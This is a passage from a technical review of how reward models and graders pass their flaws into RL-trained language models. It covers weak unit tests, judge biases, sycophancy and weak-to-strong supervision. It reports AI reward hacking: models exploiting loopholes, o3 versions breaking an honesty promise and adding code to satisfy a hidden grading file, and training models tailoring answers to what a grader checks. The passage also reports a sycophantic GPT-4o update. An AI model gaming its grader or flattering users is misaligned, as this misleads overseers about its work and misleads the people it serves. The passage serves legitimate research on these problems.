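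Because the errors existed from the start, Zhang could predict where they would earn rewards. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and, among those that passed the weak tests, measured the share that failed the thorough ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On tasks flagged as leaky, 46 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2 percent on the others. As with exposure, testing the checker on the policy's own answers located the problem before training, but here the problem did not grow.

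Training pushed the policy toward some wrong programs. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so training rewarded only wrong programs. In groups where correct and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so training favored neither.

The earlier explanation, that a wrong program is rarely useful for more than one task, also fits the exposure account. Training can produce many false positives in total even when any single reusable behavior accounts for almost none of them.

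*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a contrasting result for more general flaws. In four games built with different loopholes, models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. The loopholes included a flawed measure of success, a reward that the model could tamper with, and a task in which the model evaluated itself.

Zhang's result applies to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short Python tasks and 400 training steps. With five runs per condition, the experiment could not reliably detect losses between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Damage could also fall mainly on new tasks whose own tests are leaky. On those tasks, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training with weak tests, but another model did better by a similar amount.

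Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps on the same tasks and again found no growth in false positives. For one model this is good evidence, because the test could have detected a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps. For the other, the test would have missed a total rise of four points about 63 percent of the time. Neither run shows what a much larger model would do. It might notice that a task has only a few predictable tests and write a program that satisfies just those.

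### Exploiting a flaw in new situations

A policy may also exploit a flaw on prompts where it has never tried to. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game that shows how this could happen, although the game involves a useful action rather than a flaw. Models can use a familiar key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer, which is sometimes better. They first learned from example decisions and then received rewards for success.

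When one in 23 of the example decisions was a switch to the hammer, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned when to switch. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' preference for the key and made them perform worse than before. So far, this fits the exposure account, because the policy needs enough early successes with an action to learn it.

In one run, however, the policy's probability of switching under one of the game's rules rose by 93 percentage points, even though it never tried the hammer under that rule during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports that the number of attempts at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended instead on whether the run as a whole had begun to use the hammer.

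The same could happen with a judge's flaws. If a policy learns on mathematics problems that confident claims earn rewards, it may start making them in answers about law, even if it never did so before. An audit that measures exposure separately for each subject would then underestimate the risk in law.

### Policies that aim at the grader

The exposure account assumes that a policy finds a flaw by chance and that training then reinforces exploiting it. A capable policy might instead work out what its grader rewards, for example by reading a grading script left in its working folder, and produce that deliberately. It could then exploit a flaw that thousands of earlier samples had not triggered.

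*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to follow the grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

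The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They used fine-tuning because a model that reads such a claim in a prompt may disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

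The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which did not include safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second set of tests used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed little during training, so the later models had probably not just become better at absorbing the documents.

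Training a model to cheat on tests also made its behavior depend more on what it believed about the grader. Opposite beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version trained to cheat by 86 points.

These experiments supplied the models' beliefs, so they don't measure how well a model can discover a real grader's flaws. But there are signs that models try. In one transcript, a version of o3 added an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden grading file checked for it. Højmark and colleagues also cite early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. The o3 transcripts were hand-picked, so they show that this behavior occurs but not how often.

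Exposure is a less reliable forecast when the policy seeks reward. Such a policy can change its answers as soon as it learns something about the grader, so its past answers no longer show which flaws it will hit. The habit of thinking about the grader can also earn rewards from many flaws at once, even if each flaw alone has too little exposure to spread.

More varied training could strengthen the policy's habit of working out what the grader checks. Suppose all 256 answers in a step come from one type of task, and the policy has a trick that works only there, with an exposure of 3.1. If the developers spread the 256 answers over ten types of task, the trick's exposure falls to 0.31, because only a tenth of the answers can use it. Now suppose the policy tries to work out what the grader checks in 0.5 percent of its answers to every type of task, and succeeds 90 percent of the time. This reasoning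 has an exposure of 1.2 in both cases, which is lower than the trick's exposure with one type of task but higher with ten.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like this one, which so far are mostly qualitative. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied training must be.

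If a policy has learned a narrow trick, a standard remedy is to add tasks on which the trick fails, so that training discourages it. But a policy that correctly anticipates each grader will adapt to the new tasks and still earn full reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that training then cannot penalize the underlying strategy.

It is uncertain how widely reward-seeking develops. The evidence that it grows during training comes from a single o3 run, and the size of the trend varied between tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find it. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. It suggests, though, that this kind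 of reinforcement learning need not make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

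## Biases the judge rewards

Every answer has a length, a tone and a layout, so if a judge gives higher scores to long, agreeable or confident answers, the bias affects training from the first step. A judge can reward an odd trick, such as answering with a single brace, only after the policy happens to produce it.

A bias that the judge rewards can start with the people who compare answers, grow in the reward model trained on their choices, and grow again in the policy. It can also shrink at either of the last two stages.

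### From raters to reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and reward models respond to five qualities in answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each quality, a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate it, for instance by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answers to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per quality.

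On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward models liked them. The correlation between having more of a quality and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Across all five qualities, the models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39 percent of pairs, and the reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A strong preference is not always a flaw, since the models chose the version with a list about 90 percent of the time and people liked lists about as much.

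The four reward models were all trained on the same set of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, raters preferred it slightly, choosing it 54.4 percent of the time, but the reward models preferred it strongly. A likely reason is that jargon is easier to detect than quality, so a reward model can use jargon as a proxy for quality.

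Developers have tried to fix one such shortcut, length bias. Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets. Other researchers responded with reward models that score length and quality separately, or with training data chosen to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each model scored a wrong answer against a right one, and the right answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words).

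An older reward model based on DeBERTa usually chose the right answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models made the opposite mistake and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, but overcorrected.

All five reward models favored confident wording. They gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this phrase to right answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average.

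### When rater bias tilts the reward

Researchers have followed agreement with the user from raters to policy more closely than any other bias. If a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is yes", the model can agree or correct the mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' choices lead a reward model to score agreement higher than correction.

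Only mixed pairs matter, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is the average log-odds:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the reward model has unlimited data and can match the raters' choices perfectly, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, so the reward favors agreement on average exactly when B is positive.

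Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score slightly lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average score advantage, B, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09.

Strong optimization can still make agreement more common. Here, plausible answers that agree score 0.41 points higher than the corrections, so at β = 2 a policy that agreed half the time before training would agree 67 percent of the time afterward.

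Real reward models do not match raters exactly, so B guarantees a tilt toward agreement only if it exceeds a margin. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 56 percent of the time.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is stronger when raters wrote the prompts themselves. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, human raters judged answers to other people's questions and chose the flattering version only about half the time, which the conjecture could help explain. AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

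Hiring more raters and discarding those who disagree with the rest may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work under the same conditions, which can push them all in the same direction. If everyone labels in a hurry and picks the pleasant answer, their agreement looks like reliability.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user who is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and three public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

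The model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or less hedged. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the candidate answers the same and changing only the user's message. They used questions that each reward model had judged correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it between 24 and 63 percent of the time, depending heavily on the model. An agreement bias therefore exists apart from style.

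### From the reward to the policy

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts what a policy does. They divided the prompts into those where the reward favored agreement and those where it favored correction, and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, agreement with false beliefs became more common on the first group and less common on the second, as predicted.

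This result partly follows from the setup, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But a tilt measured on one model's answers also carried over to another model's, which the setup did not guarantee. The evidence from training is more limited. It comes from one pair of public models, and the one trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the one trained without it. The comparison did not include a policy trained on an untilted reward.

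Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, planted a bias in the labels and traced it through a reward model to a policy trained with GRPO. They used questions that people often get wrong in well-known ways. In one, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The training labels marked the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one.

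The researchers then trained a second policy on the same labels but gave less weight to suspicious ones. An AI model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the reward model learned less from choices with high estimates. If a suspicious label counts 0.2 and an ordinary one 0.9, three biased labels initially have a combined influence of 0.6, so one correct label can outweigh them. The resulting policy favored biased answers significantly less often than the one trained with equal weights. Only the label weighting differed between the two policies, so this result shows that the bias in the labels had reached the first policy.

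Some biases in a reward model barely affect the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps using GRPO with a KL penalty. The judge was one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to favor confident wrong answers. Yet the policy's average stated confidence (about 0.80) and factual accuracy both stayed at their starting levels.

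Hedging phrases and stated confidence levels are different measures, so the two results are not fully comparable. The policy may also have hedged too rarely for the reward to change its behavior much, or the KL penalty may have kept it close to the starting model. Either way, a bias that shows up clearly in tests of a reward model need not pass through to the policy in a training run of ordinary length.

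### Two cases from OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The people who give these ratings also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation.

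OpenAI believed that this reward and the update's other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A policy can therefore become more biased when the weight on a competing reward falls, even if no judge has become more biased.

The tests before release did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations looked good but did not track sycophancy, and the users in a small trial liked the new model. The trial had much the same blind spot as the new reward, since both depended on what users liked. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it included no comparison run without the new reward.

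In a second, less serious case, OpenAI traced a verbal habit to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI compared training answers that contained these words with answers to the same tasks that did not (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). One reward, designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality, tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

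Responses using ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The biased reward applied only to that personality, but the habit spread to responses without it, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and its fine-tuning data contained many such mentions. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training data that strengthens the habit. Correcting the reward does not break this loop if the old answers stay in the data. The account does not show how much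 of GPT-5.5's habit came from the data and how much from its own reinforcement learning.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

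λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example, m₁ is 2.03 and m₀ is 1 at β = 2, so λ is 0.35. The policy then agrees 50 percent of the time after training, as it did before, instead of 67 percent.

This correction gives the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one. It does not remove the starting policy's sycophancy. It also requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a policy might learn to fool the detector, for example by endorsing the belief indirectly. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

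Other methods change the reward model itself. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for verbose and concise answers, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before scoring it. In a test with 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The reward models' accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

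The method also reduced the penalty for hedging, but it failed to fix the bias toward agreeing with users. Whenever it made a reward model less likely to favor agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, it also made the model less likely to favor agreement with a right one, or caused some other loss. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated bias. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, mostly because the models disagreed less on jargon and vagueness. On flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The models had already favored flattery less than people did, and the extra training widened that gap.

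Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained policies on a corrected reward model, which neither of the other two teams did. Their method also removes directions, but it selects which biases to correct for each new dataset. It raised one 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 20 to 56 percent on comparisons in which the better answer had the less appealing style. The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of the reward model. An independent AI judge found that the policies trained on the edited version were less sycophantic and less needlessly verbose, with about the same quality.

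Only the reward differed, so this result shows that the biases pass through to the trained policy. But the judge rated only quality, verbosity and sycophancy, and a policy can also change in ways those ratings don't cover.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a change by repeating their GRPO training with a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty to those trained with the 8-point penalty.

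| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the policy also became more confident and much less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and its sycophancy did not clearly change. Confidence and accuracy had stayed level without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused them to shift.

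A length penalty rewards a policy for dropping hedges, because doing so saves tokens. The reward model already gives confident answers higher scores, so the penalty adds to an existing reward for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

The experiment doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy has the same cause. A model may need some words to work out an answer to an open question, but hardly any to pick an option from a list. Short answers could then be less accurate even if confidence had stayed the same. A run that penalized both length and unjustified confidence would help separate the two explanations.

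It is also doubtful that the penalty removed a bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model penalized padded answers in mathematics. Its scores still rose with length on more general prompts (correlation 0.27), but the researchers chose the size of the penalty without estimating the size of the bias. Part of the harm may therefore come from a new bias toward short answers.

Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favor sycophancy, although it did not clearly increase sycophancy in the training runs.

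Training can also shorten answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of rewards meant to reduce sycophancy, reports that the simplest version of GRPO training improved the reward at first, but then the model's answers became very short. Training became stable once the researchers set a minimum length.

### What a fixed audit set can show

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers whose quality they know. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot establish whether a correction will work in training. They define the possible outcomes by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original:

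| True quality | Other unwanted qualities stay the same | At least one of them changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues' proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the original reward, the correction, the true reward and the audit set fixed. Every possible audit score also stays the same, because it depends only on what is fixed. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction leads to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, respectively.

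A simpler example with two policies shows why this is possible. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a right answer, 1.5 for a long one and 2 for a confident one, and a correction removes the points for length. Each policy writes two kinds of answer.

| Policy | Answer | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | long, confident, wrong | 3.5 | 2 |
| A | short, confident, right | 3 | 3 |
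| B | long, hedged, right | 2.5 | 1 |
| B | short, confident, wrong | 2 | 2 |

With policy A, the original judge favors the wrong answer and the corrected judge favors the right one, so the correction succeeds. With policy B, the bias toward length had been offsetting the bias toward confidence. Once the length bias is removed, training favors short, confident, wrong answers. The corrected judge gets the same result on an audit set in both cases.

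Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can get sufficient evidence another way, by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then measuring true quality and every unwanted quality in both policies' answers. They recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. To save compute, researchers can use best-of-N selection instead of full training.

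Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all this evidence. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though for two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. For 12 of the other 25, the papers reported better answers from a policy but did not track enough other qualities to rule out a substitution. For the remaining 13, the papers did not measure the effect on a policy's quality. None of the papers measured the policy's confidence, the quality that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

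One of the retested methods estimates how scores rise with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, and the method overcorrected in those comparisons. On a set of general instructions, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favored longer or shorter answers. With one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

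The proof shows that misleading cases exist, not that they are common, so a good audit score can still be evidence that a correction will help. The proof also assumes that the audit set is separate from the starting policy's own answers, as it is in standard benchmarks. Developers could instead sample many answers to each prompt from the policy they plan to train. If they also knew the answers' true quality, they could estimate the effects of training in advance, as in the covariance forecasts described earlier. Such estimates can become unreliable as the policy changes, and a sample can miss rare answers that later become common.

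The positive half of the proof is nearly true by definition. Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by true quality and a list of unwanted qualities, so anyone who measures all of these can tell the outcomes apart. Measuring them all is difficult because open-ended writing may have no trustworthy measure of true quality, and a bias can move to a quality nobody listed. The definitions also use averages, so a policy that became overconfident about medicine and too hesitant about history could appear unchanged.

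The standard is also strict because any change in a listed quality counts against a correction. A policy that becomes more accurate might reasonably become more confident too, but this would count as a contaminated success in the table if confidence were on the list. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the 30 methods had been shown to succeed, but this partly reflects how much proof they require and does not mean that all 30 failed.

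## Errors a stronger student copies from a weaker supervisor

Imitation training pushes a student toward every wrong label in its data, but the students that Burns and colleagues trained at OpenAI mostly outperformed their supervisors. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used small models as stand-ins for the people. Most later research on the effect builds on their experiments.

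### Measuring the gap a student closes

In each experiment, a small pretrained model learns a task from true labels, then labels new examples to train a larger student. A second copy of the larger model learns from true labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling. The language models all came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

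Burns and colleagues summarize each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6 percent of the time. A stronger vision model reached 64.2 percent when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when it learned from true ones. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 42 percent, and AlexNet's errors account for the missing 10.7 points. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, would have a PGR of 0. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

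Ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels worked much better on some tasks than on others.

| Task | PGR | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap is small | falls |
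| Reward modeling (predict which ChatGPT answer people prefer) | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | stays low |

In chess, training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. A chain of models of increasing size, each labeling data for the next, worked better than training the largest model directly on the weakest model's labels. The same approach helped only a little on language questions and not at all in reward modeling.

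The reward-modeling result matters most for blind spots, because a reward model's scores are used to train a policy. A reward model that recovers only a tenth of the gap will be little more accurate than its weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models, and they leave open why the result differs from those on the language tasks. They raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred.

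### Evidence of copying

A low PGR doesn't prove that the student has copied its supervisor's errors, since it may be making different ones. Accuracy during training is more direct evidence. In reward modeling, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had gone through the data once. They saw each example only once, so they can't have been memorizing individual labels. More likely, they were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modeling and 15 points on the language tasks.

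Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a student that is always right will agree with it on 70 percent of questions. The students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they must have shared some errors. This is weaker evidence of copying, because two models can independently get the same hard question wrong.

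Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although the larger ones had more capacity to learn them. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data.

A student that copies its supervisor's errors does not seem to lose the information it needs to answer correctly. On some of the language tasks, a simple linear classifier trained with true labels on a strong model's internal activity was right 72 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 78 percent when the model had first been trained on a weak supervisor's labels, compared with 82 percent for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the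 classifier's.

### Predictable and unpredictable errors

A student can copy an error pattern only if it can predict where the errors occur. To test this, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that their students could reproduce exactly. They recorded a mid-sized model's internal features on a set of science questions, then gave each supervisor some of the features and its student all of them. The students barely improved on their supervisors.

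The researchers then replaced these labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to give the same accuracy. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from one of the original supervisors. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

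On the full language tasks, the effect of wrong labels also depended on which questions they fell on, even when the share of errors was the same. Students quickly learned the errors when they fell on the longest questions, but accuracy often kept improving throughout training when they fell at random.

The most extreme test put the supervisor's verdict into the question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then copy the supervisor just by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

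A supervisor may also label easy examples reliably but be unable to label hard ones. Burns and colleagues simulated an extreme case of this by training models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by giving weight to the student's own opinion. In place of the supervisor's label, the student trains toward a mixture:

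target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The training target mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own answer, which counts as 1 if the student's probability is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The weight on the student's answer, α, rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being true and the student gives it 80 percent, which is above the cutoff. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student down toward 0.3, but the mixed target makes it slightly more confident.

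With this method, called an auxiliary confidence loss, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student rose from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors and gained less from stopping training early. The method assumes that the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. If that is false, it can entrench the student's mistakes. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. When the question contained the supervisor's verdict, the average PGR was only 4.6 percent, with an uncertainty of about 11 points.

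Another approach is to discard doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels their supervisor was most confident about, which helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate but not when they were 70 to 80 percent accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter, a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is right. The paper reports gains that build up when each student supervises the next.

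### Tests on newer models

Tests on newer models show smaller gains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B on text classification. The table shows accuracy on the kind of text used in training and on a different kind, with the PGR in brackets.

| | Same kind of text | Different kind of text |
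|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% (31%) | 68.6% (11%) |
| Student, confidence loss | 70.0% (17%) | 68.2% (0.5%) |
| Student, three supervisors combined by a method called RAVEN | 70.4% (44%) | 71.1% (75%) |
| Ceiling | 71.3% | 72.2% |

The confidence loss did worse than ordinary fine-tuning here, which fits the earlier finding that it helps mainly when the student is far stronger than its supervisor. The PGR percentages also exaggerate small differences, because the ceiling is only 1.6 points above the supervisor on the same kind of text. For example, one method that lowered accuracy by 3.5 points has a PGR of −218 percent.

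Students may do worse still when they have to imitate reasoning. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on weaker models' answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and it gained no reasoning ability. An alternative is to show the strong model some of the weak answers and have it write new ones to train on. This is promising, but it did not match training on a capable model's answers. Somerstep and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of how language models choose answers, that both methods leave an error that no amount of data removes.

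### The projection formula

A simple mathematical model separates the errors a student copies from those it drops. In this model, the labels are numerical grades for essays, and risk is the average squared error. An essay's true grade is f and the supervisor's grade is f + e, so e is the supervisor's error.

The student can produce only a limited set S of grading rules, such as weighted sums of a fixed list of features. With plenty of data, training selects the rule in S that comes closest to the supervisor's grades, f + e. This rule is the projection of f + e onto S, written P(f + e). Any quantity g splits into Pg, the part the student can represent, and Qg = g − Pg, which is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent. The squared norm ‖g‖² is the average of g² over all essays.

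The student's error is P(f + e) − f, which equals Pe − Qf. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their squares add up:

student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖², with A = ‖Qf‖²

A is the risk the student would have with true labels, since it may be unable to represent some of what determines the true grade. The supervisor's risk is ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². Subtracting the student's risk gives its gain over the supervisor:

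gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

In this model, ‖Pe‖² is exactly the part of the supervisor's error that passes through, and Qe washes out.

Suppose a student has A = 0 and its supervisor's error has size 3 in a direction the student can represent and size 4 in one it cannot. For example, the supervisor might favor long essays and a certain typeface, and the student's features might include length but not typeface. The supervisor's risk is 3² + 4² = 25. The student copies only the preference for length, so its risk is 9, a gain of 16 over the supervisor. If the student could represent typeface but not length, its risk would be 16 and its gain 9. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, but the student's risk is 64 percent lower than the supervisor's in the first and 36 percent lower in the second.

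A student can also do worse than its supervisor. In the first case, if A were 20, the student's risk would be 29 and its gain −4. Random errors don't correlate with any feature, so with enough data they become part of Qe and disappear, much as they tend to cancel under reinforcement.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a somewhat more general form of the result for one supervisor. Their S need not consist of weighted sums, as long as a blend of any two rules in S is also in S. If S contains the true rule, the student's gain is at least its misfit, the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. In the first example, the misfit and the gain are both 16.

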